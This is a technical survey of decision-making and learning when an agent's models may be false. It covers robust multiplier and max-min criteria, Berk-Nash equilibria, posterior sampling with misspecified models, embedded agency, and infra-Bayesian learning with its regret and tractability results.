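The right λ also depends on the size of the stakes. At λ = 10, the agent prefers the plan to a sure 8. If all payments are ten times larger, the plan is worth only 23.0 to her and she takes the sure 80. A max-min agent would make the same choice at both scales, because her preferences satisfy certainty independence. Some people will find it reasonable to trust a model for small decisions and not for large ones. But a designer who changes the units of reward must rescale λ to match.

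In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) explain that, within a broad class of cautious preferences, certainty independence singles out max-min rules and the sure-thing principle singles out multiplier rules, a result that follows 2011 work by Tomasz Strzalecki. An agent who uses the multiplier criterion with a single reference model q for the urn therefore cannot make Ellsberg's choices. She ranks bets with the same prizes by their probabilities under q, and no q makes both "red" and "black or yellow" more probable than their alternatives.

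She also avoids reversing her plan when her utility depends only on the final outcome. The closed form contains an ordinary average under q, which splits into separate averages for each message, as a Bayesian's does. Her choices are the same as those of a Bayesian who believes q and is more averse to risk. So a single reference model keeps her consistent and gives her some protection against model error, but it does not capture the doubt about probabilities that made Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable.

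### Several models, all possibly false

Bocconi University's *When Models Are Wrong* gives the example of a government that must decide whether and how to tax carbon dioxide emissions. It relies on climate scenarios from different scientific communities, which use different models, and every one of those models may leave something out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues devised a criterion for such cases. They call the models that the agent can defend on scientific or other substantive grounds structured models, and collect them in a set Q. All other distributions are unstructured, and serve only to test how much the agent could lose if every structured model is false:

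V(f) = min over p of { Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

The penalty c(p, q) is zero only when p and q are the same, so nature's penalty for choosing p depends on how far p lies from the nearest structured model. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the agent can apply the multiplier formula to each structured model and take the lowest result.

This version takes the worst case twice, over the structured models and over departures from them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give versions that separate the two attitudes. One of them combines the multiplier values V(q) using a prior μ over the structured models:

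V = −ξ ln Σ μ(q) exp(−V(q)/ξ)

The parameter λ in V(q) represents the agent's fear that no structured model is true. ξ represents her attitude to not knowing which structured model fits best, and a lower ξ means more caution. If every model is false, μ(q) cannot be the probability that q is true, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the probability the agent assigns to q being the best approximation in the set.

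Suppose one model gives the earlier plan a 90% chance of success, another gives it 80%, and the agent considers them equally likely to fit best. The four extreme combinations of attitudes value the plan as follows:

| | Average of the two models | Worse of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| No fear that both are false | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| Fear that both are false (λ = 5) | 6.71 | 5.88 |

If the agents are offered a sure payment of 7, those who fear that none of their models is true take it, and the others choose the plan. If the payment is 8.2, only the agent who averages her models and trusts them chooses the plan. When ξ and λ are both 5, the plan is worth 6.64, exactly what the multiplier criterion gives for a single model with an 85% chance of success. An agent with equal parameters therefore treats doubt about which model fits best the same as fear that none is true.

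### Caution as an axiom

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings of prospects. The first contains only preferences the agent can justify, so it may leave some pairs unranked. She can justify preferring prospect f to prospect g only if f does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. The second ranking governs her actual choices and must cover every pair. An axiom called caution connects the two by requiring her to choose a sure prospect whenever she cannot justify preferring an uncertain one to it.

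Caution makes the agent use the worst structured model, and without it she may average the models instead. Whether she should be cautious is hard to settle by argument. A sure outcome is a natural default for a regulator who must justify every risk to others, but someone who always defaults to it will turn down many prospects that are good under nearly all her models. The axioms show what worst-case planning commits an agent to, but rejecting caution is not a logical error.

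They also show that if the agent's preferences satisfy certainty independence, their criterion reduces to max-min over the structured models, and the agent ignores departures from those models, other than mixtures of them. She may know that all her models are false, but she chooses as if one of them were true. Taking the worst case over a short list of models therefore doesn't protect against errors that all of them share. Andrews and colleagues allow a designer to keep the max-min form and gain some protection by widening the set to include distributions that she has no particular theory for.

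In its main form, the criterion excludes any danger to which every structured model assigns zero probability, however much the agent distrusts those models. The earlier Kullback–Leibler sets have the same limit. Dropping one of the axioms permits other distances without this restriction.

If the cost function stays the same, adding a structured model can never raise the value of the agent's best option. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that holding the cost function fixed may be the wrong comparison, since a fuller list of models may leave her less afraid that all of them are false. In the example, adding the 80% model lowers the plan's value from 7.53 to 5.88 at λ = 5. But if adding it also makes her less afraid, so that λ rises to 20, the value becomes 7.56.

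Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set aside the question of dynamic consistency by having the agent commit to a plan at the start. The reversal returns if she chooses again later. If every possible urn is a structured model, then at any λ she prefers "black or yellow" at first and switches to red on learning that the ball is not yellow, because she still values each bet by the urn in which it is least likely to win.

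### Uses in games and statistics

Formenti applies the criterion to games that people play repeatedly against strangers, seeing only part of what the others do. Each player chooses the best action given conjectures consistent with what she has seen, but fears that all of them are false. In the standard theory, every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing her action alone) can persist under these conditions. Formenti proves that some equilibria in which players randomise cannot. A player randomises only if she is indifferent between her actions. Suppose one action yields 5 for certain, and the other yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, depending on what her opponent does. An expected-utility player is indifferent, but for a player who uses the criterion with λ = 5, the risky action is worth only 2.83, so she stops choosing it.

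*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) separates the agent's beliefs about the models from her attitude to ambiguity and from her fear of misspecification. A single number, ε, represents this fear and makes her assessment of risk more robust. The paper shows that, under certain regularity conditions, in the long run this keeps her from underestimating the quantity she cares about, even if her models are false.

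Andrews and colleagues consider a statistician who wants to estimate a quantity such as the effect of a treatment. Her model of the trial may be wrong because, for example, staff gave the treatment more often to patients who were already doing badly. She may still trust some of the model's implications, such as the average of a particular measurement. Their constrained multiplier criterion allows departures from the model, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but only to distributions that agree with the implications she trusts. The method assumes that the true effect still has a clear meaning when the model is false.

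In large samples, fear of misspecification sometimes doesn't change the best decision. If a statistician minimises squared error and either imposes no constraints or constrains only certain averages, the maximum likelihood estimator, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, is still optimal. Economists who distrust a full model often estimate it from only a few of its implications. Andrews and colleagues find that this wastes information unless the economist's aversion to misspecification is extreme.

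Their statistician still has to choose λ and may have no good way to do so. For problems with one unknown parameter and one constraint, Andrews and colleagues tested simple rules meant to perform reasonably well across different levels of concern about misspecification. These rules performed almost as well as far more flexible ones.

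## What a Bayesian agent does when no hypothesis is true

The multiplier criterion and similar criteria make an agent cautious in case all its models are false, but Bayes' rule does not. The probabilities of the agent's hypotheses always add up to 1, so when one hypothesis becomes less probable, another has to become more probable, even if both fit the data badly.

### Berk's theorem

If an agent learns from independent observations, all from the same distribution, its posterior concentrates in the long run on the hypotheses for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from the hypothesis is smallest. The statistician Robert Berk worked this out in 1966, and the statement here follows Ghosh (2025), *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*.

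To see why, compare two hypotheses, h and g. An observation x multiplies the odds of h against g by h(x)/g(x), so it adds ln[h(x)/g(x)] to the logarithm of the odds. If the true distribution is P, this addition averages

KL(P, g) − KL(P, h)

per observation. When h is closer to the truth, the average is positive, and the log odds grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations. Nothing in this argument requires h to be true.

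If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's belief may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent who thinks the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, and a difference of 10 gives odds of 59,049 to one. Heads and tails repeatedly swap the lead, so the agent is nearly certain of one false hypothesis for a long stretch and then nearly certain of the other.

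### The closest hypothesis can recommend the wrong action

Suppose a safe action always pays 0.7, and a risky action pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent's only hypotheses about the risky action are that it succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.9. The divergences are

- for 0.2: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.382
- for 0.9: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

so belief should settle on 0.9.

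With posterior sampling, the agent takes the risky action whenever it draws 0.9 from its current belief and the safe action whenever it draws 0.2. Suppose for now that it sees the risky action's outcome at every step, even when it takes the safe action. If it starts with even odds and sees 600 successes in 1,000 steps, the odds in favour of 0.9 are about 5 × 10³⁰ to one. From then on it takes the risky action practically every time. It expects 0.9 per step but gets 0.6, when the safe action would have given 0.7. It keeps losing 0.1 per step indefinitely, while further data make it more confident in 0.9.

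The hypothesis that fits worse would have led to the better action. Divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts outcomes, but the agent's choice depends only on whether the chance of success is above or below 0.7.

The agent's belief settles slowly because the two divergences are similar. The hypothesis 0.9 is ahead whenever the observed success rate is above 58%. The chance of this is about 62% after 100 observations and 90% after 1,000.

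### When actions determine the data

If the agent sees the risky action's results only when it takes that action, it learns nothing from the safe action, and each failure of the risky action makes it less likely to try again. The agent never stops trying for good, so it still settles on 0.9 eventually, but this can take an extremely long time. If its first three tries fail, which happens 6.4% of the time, the odds are 512 to one against 0.9, and the agent waits about 500 steps on average before it tries again. In roughly half of all runs, the probability it assigns to 0.9 drops below one in a million at some point. During these waits the agent takes the better action, but it does so because it believes the worse-fitting hypothesis.

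Actions can also change which hypothesis fits best. A hypothesis may predict well in the states and actions that one policy produces and badly in those that another produces. The agent's beliefs and policy then depend on each other.

Esponda and Pouzo describe the possible resting points of this process, which they call Berk-Nash equilibria. An equilibrium consists of a stationary policy, which they call a strategy, and a distribution m, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state and takes each action there. There must also be a belief about the hypotheses such that:

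1. The strategy is optimal for the MDP whose transition probabilities are the average of the hypotheses under that belief, with the belief held fixed.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that fit best where the agent actually goes. These are the hypotheses θ that minimise Σ m(s, a) KL(P(· | s, a), P_θ(· | s, a)), where P is the true transition model and the sum runs over states and actions.
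3. The distribution m is what the strategy produces in the long run under the true transition model.

The weights m(s, a) in the second condition mean that errors about actions the agent never takes cost a hypothesis nothing.

### A monopolist who misreads demand

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist sets a low or a high price in each period and sells either one unit or none. A sale makes another sale more likely in the next period, but she believes that only the current price matters. Suppose the prices are 3 and 4, she has no costs, and the true chances of a sale are as follows:

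| | Price 3 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After a period with a sale | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| After a period without one | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If she always charges 3, she sells in 75% of periods and earns 2.25 on average. But if she occasionally tries 4, it sells 60% of the time and appears to earn 2.40, so she raises her price. If she always charges 4, she sells in half of all periods and earns 2.00 on average, but occasional trials of 3 appear to earn 2.10.

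In the equilibrium, she charges 4 in two-thirds of periods and 3 in the rest, and she sells in 60% of all periods. She sells 54% of the time at the high price and 72% of the time at the low price, so each price appears to earn 2.16. All three conditions hold, since she is indifferent between the prices, her estimates match the sales she sees at each price, and her mixture of prices produces those sales. She would earn 2.47 on average by charging 4 after a sale and 3 otherwise, but under every hypothesis she considers, she has no reason to look at the last period's sales.

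The definition also admits equilibria that depend on untested beliefs. If she has never charged 4 and believes nobody would pay it, she can keep charging 3 forever. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases with a stricter definition that requires the equilibrium to survive small amounts of experimentation.

Another of their examples is a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce. Suppose she gets an offer in 40% of periods overall but in only 30% of the periods in which she is fired. She can only see whether an offer arrives when she is out of work, so her estimate of the chance of an offer lies between these figures. If she accepts jobs more readily, a larger share of her periods out of work are ones in which she has just been fired, so her estimate falls. She ends up accepting wages that are too low.

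### When behaviour settles down

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some hypothesis allows for everything that can happen and a few technical conditions hold. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to many problems with infinitely many states and actions, such as those with continuous prices or incomes.

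If an impatient agent's strategy and the frequencies of its states and actions converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For a patient agent, the proof also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more, whatever action it takes. This is because a patient agent considers how its beliefs will change, while the equilibrium treats beliefs as fixed.

For example, an agent can take 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 to enter another round in which it can take 2/3 or make a bet. The bet pays 3 or 0 depending on a hidden fact, and the agent thinks both values of that fact equally likely. Entering reveals the fact, and the available bet is always the losing one. A planner that kept its belief fixed at one half would value the bet at 1.5 and enter. An agent that updates its belief knows it would refuse the bet, so it takes the 2/3 at once. This behaviour is settled, but if the agent is patient,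 no Berk-Nash equilibrium includes it.

None of this guarantees that behaviour settles. In 1991, the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can switch between prices forever. A mixed equilibrium like the one above also requires the agent to be exactly indifferent between actions, which real agents rarely are. Esponda and Pouzo suggest that small random changes in payoffs determine each choice. In their companion paper on situations without changing states, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016), they add that an agent that always optimises exactly may be unable to reach some equilibria from any reasonable prior.

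### Posterior sampling with false models

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what posterior sampling does when an agent has two actions and two models, both possibly false. If the models recommend different actions, three patterns are possible, apart from borderline cases:

- Self-confirming: the results of each model's recommended action favour that model. Belief settles on one of the two, and early luck decides which.
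- Uniform dominance: the results of both actions favour the same model, and belief settles on it.
- Self-defeating: the results of each model's recommended action favour the other model. Belief never settles. It keeps fluctuating, with a long-run distribution that does not depend on where it started.

They apply this to a firm that misjudges how strongly customers react to price. Suppose the firm believes that raising the price by 1 lowers demand by 1, and that demand at a price of zero is either 12 or 8. With no costs, its best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand one. The table compares the models' predictions with two possible truths, leaving out random variation:

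| Price p | High-demand model | Low-demand model | Truth is 15 − 2p | Truth is 7.5 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

If true demand is 15 − 2p, the firm underestimates how much customers care about price. When it charges 6, sales are closer to the low-demand model's prediction, so the firm moves toward charging 4. When it charges 4, sales are closer to the high-demand model's prediction, so it moves back toward 6. In the long run it charges each price half the time and earns an average of 23 per period, compared with 28 if it always charged 4.

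If true demand is 7.5 − 0.5p, the firm overestimates how strongly customers respond to price, and sales at each price support the model under which that price is optimal. If the firm starts with even odds on the two models, it is equally likely to end up charging 6, which earns 27, or 4, which earns 22.

The endless switching in the first case depends on the firm having only two models and drawing one at random. As Dai and colleagues note, the same kind of error leads to a stable equilibrium if the firm considers a continuous range of intercepts and maximises its expected profit. With true demand of 15 − 2p, such a firm would settle at a price of 5 and sell 5 units on average, which is what its model predicts with an intercept of 10. It would earn 25, while the best price, 3.75, would earn 28.1.

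Dai and colleagues list uniform dominance as a case with no long-run regret, but only because they assume that the action that looks best under the dominant model is the better one. This assumption fails in the example with 0.2 and 0.9, where the worse action looks best under the model the evidence favors. The example is a borderline case of dominance, since the safe action gives no evidence for or against either model.

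With more than two models, an agent's belief can keep moving among all of them only if some mixture of the recommended actions would, on average, favour no model over the others. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the average evidence from each action is random and symmetric around zero, such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−m) for m models, or about 0.2% for ten. The agent therefore usually stops believing some models, though its belief may keep fluctuating among the rest. Real candidate models often share assumptions, so their errors are unlikely to be random in this way.

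*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), an earlier working paper, studies how fast posterior sampling discards bad hypotheses. If some hypotheses fit worse than a rival by at least a fixed margin whichever action the agent takes, their total probability shrinks exponentially on average. In the paper's simulations, the agent assumed reward was a quadratic function of its action. When the true function had more than one peak, the most probable parameter values did not settle on a single point, and average regret levelled off instead of falling to zero. Dai still describes this regret as fairly robust compared with the correctly specified case, so the lasting loss may be modest in problems of this kind.

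### An agent smaller than its environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about cannot avoid misspecification by considering more hypotheses. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole environment. Bayesian learning starts with many complete hypotheses and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, so if the agent cannot hold even one correct hypothesis, any that remain are false.

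An agent smaller than its world could still have a true hypothesis about it, because a short description can generate a large world. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might know the true physical laws and the starting conditions. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, and it could not compute what its true hypothesis implies in enough detail to get those probabilities.

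An agent also has difficulty forming accurate beliefs when those beliefs affect what they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see her map and deliberately build a different route, so no map she draws can be accurate. Players in a game who try to predict and outwit each other face a similar problem, which game theorists usually avoid by letting the players randomise.

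Some guarantees hold without realizability. If the agent gives a hypothesis h a prior probability of π(h), the probability it assigns to any sequence of observations is at least π(h) times the probability h assigns. If total prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole sequence, the agent's loss can therefore exceed that of h by at most −ln π(h), however long it observes. In the example with 0.2 and 0.9, the loss of an agent with even prior odds never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

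This bound measures the agent only against its own hypotheses, and it covers predictions but not decisions. The agent that settles on 0.9 satisfies it while losing 0.1 at every step. Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability. Beliefs may oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may be badly wrong.

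AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. It predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even if the true environment is not computable, but the existing proofs that it acts well all assume that the true environment is among those it considers (realizability). AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is a poor guide to agents that have to fit inside the world they are modelling.

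### When a false model is good enough

Demski and Garrabrant's argument shows that an embedded agent should expect its models to be false. The agent may still choose well, because many errors do not matter, as Box's remark about mice and tigers implied.

Whether a false model is good enough depends on the decision. In the example with 0.2 and 0.9, the agent that settles on 0.9 chooses wrongly only if the safe payment lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the safe action paid 0.5, the agent would reach the same belief and lose nothing. In Ghosh's example, an agent tracks a process in which each value depends partly on the one before. The agent wrongly assumes that the random shocks follow a normal distribution, but it still learns correctly how strongly each value depends on the last. That would be enough for a decision that depends only on average values, though perhaps not for one that depends on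 rare large shocks.

Adding hypotheses can also help. If the agent considered every success rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it would settle on a value less than 0.1 from the truth, so its loss per step would always be below 0.1. If the true rate were 0.6, which is on the list, the agent would lose nothing in the long run.

A finer list of hypotheses does not help when they all share a false assumption. The firm that settles at a price of 5 already considers every possible intercept, but it has the slope wrong. If it tried the best price, 3.75, for a while, it would sell 7.5 units instead of the 6.25 its model predicted. It would conclude that demand is stronger than it thought, with an intercept of 11.25, and raise its price to about 5.63.

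The simulation lemma generalises the "good enough" reply. If a model's predictions are nearly right for every state and action, the plan it produces can be only a limited amount worse than the best plan. But Bayesian learning favours hypotheses that predict well for states and actions the agent has already experienced. The firm's predictions at a price of 5 are exactly right on average, and its mistake concerns prices it does not charge. So the reply is convincing when the agent has evidence about the alternatives it is comparing, or when one option is better by a wide margin. It is weak when the agent infers the value of untried actions from an assumption it never tests.

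The agent cannot tell from its confidence which of these situations it is in. Odds of 5 × 10³⁰ to one in favour of 0.9 mean only that 0.2 fits the data much worse. The agent would reach the same odds whether the safe action gave a reward of 0.5, which would make its false belief harmless, or 0.7, which would make it lose reward at every step.

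## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, so a mistake about any detail makes it false. Demski and Garrabrant argued that an agent smaller than its environment cannot get every detail right, and Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that no agent can even treat every environment as possible. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making in which a hypothesis can specify some regularities and leave everything else open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) introduced it in 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

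### A hypothesis as a set of distributions

One of their examples is the hypothesis that every other bit in an endless sequence is 0. Suppose this is true, and the remaining bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to compute. Any complete hypothesis the agent can hold will give the wrong probabilities for those bits. But the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0 contains the true distribution, whatever the process is.

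This set is a credal set, which means that it is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains every distribution that its members approach as a limit). As Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adding the missing mixtures and limits to a set leaves the worst-case value of every decision unchanged, so both properties can be assumed without loss of generality.

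The agent applies the max-min rule to this set, valuing each prospect by its lower expectation, the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. If the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, it can guess 0 for the regular bits and always be right. For the others, it can toss a coin and be right half the time, as long as the bits do not depend on the toss. This strategy guarantees an expected reward of 0.75 per bit, whereas an agent with no hypothesis about the sequence could guarantee only 0.5.

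Kosoy also gives a more practical example, in which a program sets the traffic lights of a small city. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each day the program receives the number of trips on each road. Each of its hypotheses fixes the average number of trips on the third road and the average total number of leisure trips. The hypotheses leave open the split between beach and cinema, because it may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

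Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the third road each day, each set of lights has a 60-second cycle, and every light must be red for between 10 and 50 seconds. In Kosoy's model, a driver's chance of meeting a red light is the fraction of the cycle for which it is red, and the average wait is then half the length of the red. The total waiting time per day is as follows:

| Red light for leisure drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
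|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on both routes | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 20 seconds on the beach route, 50 on the cinema route | 104 minutes | 279 minutes |

A planner that has seen a month of beach trips and assumes a fixed split will choose the uneven setting, which is best as long as the residents keep going to the beach. The even setting has the best guarantee because its total does not depend on the split.

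An agent can assign prior weights to many such hypotheses. It then values a plan at the weighted average of the plan's lower expectations, so it takes the worst case within each hypothesis but not across them.

### Affine measures and their update

A max-min agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately may abandon a good plan halfway, as the agent with Ellsberg's urn did. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by storing more than a probability distribution for each possibility. An affine measure consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a prospect f the value

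λ E_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f under μ. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes an event, it updates every affine measure in its set:

1. Keep only the histories in which the event happens, and multiply λ by the probability that μ gave to the event.
2. Add to b the expected reward from the histories that the event rules out, counting each history by the old λ and its probability.
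3. Shift and rescale all the measures together, so that a reward of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every case is worth 1.

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate this with a coin-tossing example. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy environment, it earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads environment, after heads it earns 0 for saying "heads" and 1 for saying "tails", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

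After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. If it also says "tails" after heads, it earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5. If it says "heads" after heads, it earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" every time is therefore the better plan.

Now suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment separately on that result. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

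With affine measures, the first two steps of the update reduce both scales to 0.5. The offset for Copy becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is what the agent would have earned on average from tails, and the offset for Reverse Heads becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The answers then have these values:

| After heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
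| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The third step sets both scales to 1 and the offsets to 0.5 and 0, which changes the worst cases to 0 and 0.5 but not their order.

The agent with Ellsberg's urn also keeps her original bet under this update, because the offset for each urn preserves what the bet would have won if the ball had been yellow.

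The update keeps the agent consistent by giving up consequentialism, because the best answer after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, Copy's offset would be 0, and saying "heads" would have the better worst case, 0.25 rather than 0. An agent that updates this way has to know what it planned to do in cases that did not arise and what it would have earned in them.

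For a single distribution, the update is Bayes' rule. An agent that considers only Copy has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 after heads. A constant reward of 0 is worth 0.5 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, so the third step subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5. The result is Copy's ordinary conditional distribution, with a scale of 1 and no offset. If the agent averages several distributions with prior weights, the first and third steps change those weights exactly as Bayes' rule does.

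The example assumes the agent cannot randomise. With a private coin, it could say "heads" a quarter of the time after heads and guarantee 0.625. Diffractor and Vanessa use deterministic policies throughout because they don't want to assume the agent has a source of randomness that its environment cannot read or influence.

### Regret against a worst-case value

If a hypothesis leaves the agent's surroundings partly open, no single policy is the best one for that hypothesis in every case. Kosoy therefore compares the agent with what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. For a hypothesis h that gives each action a a credal set h(a) of outcome distributions, this value is

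V(h) = max over a of min over P in h(a) of E_P[reward]

and the regret over T rounds is T × V(h) minus the agent's expected total reward. In the traffic example, V(h) corresponds to 150 minutes of waiting per day. A program that always uses the even setting has no regret, even if everyone goes to the beach every day and 104 minutes was possible.

Several hypotheses of this kind can be true at once. Suppose the program also considers the narrower hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach, and the residents all do. Both hypotheses are then true, and low regret against the narrower one requires a waiting time close to 104 minutes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis will earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

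The earlier sections on robust planning took the set of possible models as given. Here the agent has to learn which set is correct. In each round, the true distribution can be any member of that set, and it can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

### Bounds on learning

Kosoy proves that, in certain bandit problems, an algorithm's regret over N rounds grows in proportion to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic between hypotheses. It keeps the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out and picks the action with the highest guarantee under the most favourable one. If the guarantee is accurate, the agent does well, and if it is too high, the outcomes provide evidence against the hypothesis.

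The bound applies to the traffic example and to a medical one, in which a doctor treats a patient each month for three symptoms. Studies have established how two of the symptoms depend on the treatment, apart from a few unknown numbers for each patient, and the third is unpredictable. In both examples, the agent must see the outcome itself, such as the trips on each road, and not only its reward. The credal sets must also depend on the unknown numbers in a regular, nearly linear way. When there is a clear gap between the best action and the others, in a sense Kosoy defines, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N.

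Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider class of problems, including episodic reinforcement learning. They assume that the reward function is known and that at least one hypothesis is true, meaning that nature always picks from the credal set this hypothesis assigns to the agent's action. In their method, an estimator predicts the outcomes of each action, and a decision rule picks actions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible hypotheses guarantee or help distinguish between those hypotheses. Because nature may change its behaviour, an estimator that averages past outcomes can be too optimistic round after round, so they use one that imitates a prediction market.

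For an MDP with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is proportional to

H √(S³AT)

where the agent does not know which distributions nature can choose from. The best earlier bound was proportional to H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the new formula gives about a fifth of the old one, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy reduce the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from its square to the dimension itself. They show that a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient determines whether regret can grow more slowly than T by some fixed power. Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, however, and they leave aside how long the algorithm takes to run.

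### When the computation is feasible

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of problems that an agent can learn in polynomial time with regret proportional to √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. No learner can do better in this class, because it includes ordinary linear bandits, which already have a lower bound of that order. The result needs four conditions:

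- the possible actions fill a ball, and so do the possible outcomes;
- the reward is linear in the action and the outcome;
- each hypothesis fixes some linear relations between the action and the average outcome, and leaves everything else open;
- those relations never come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball, where a small error could move the agent's prediction a long way from any outcome that nature can produce.

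The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome supported by the evidence so far. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far from the ellipsoid count less, and plays the action with the highest score. It repeats this action until the average outcome has moved clearly away from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. A simpler version that plays each chosen action for a fixed number of rounds has regret proportional to T^(2/3). At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the corresponding term for the first version is 1,000.

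The agent may never identify the true hypothesis. If some behavior that the hypothesis allows never occurs, the agent won't learn about it, but it loses nothing by not knowing.

Small changes to the class make learning NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), if the actions form a general polytope, or if the relations may include products of the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In each case, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not always make learning easy.

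A problem whose outcome is one of a finite list of possibilities leads naturally to a simplex, so many ordinary problems lie outside the tractable class. The traffic example also lies outside it, because waiting time is not linear in the length of the lights. A small problem outside the class may still be feasible to solve. Independent checking is more important than usual because the results are very new and Kosoy and Pathak disclose that language models drafted the proofs in the appendix over several rounds of feedback.

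### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extreme points of its set of affine measures. This is enough because the worst case always occurs at an extreme point, and the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new extreme points.

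Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single affine measure and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The two agents' results were identical, as the theory predicts.

Another bandit had success rates that could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of rates, so some pulled arm 1, whose success rate could be as low as 0.3. This baseline is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

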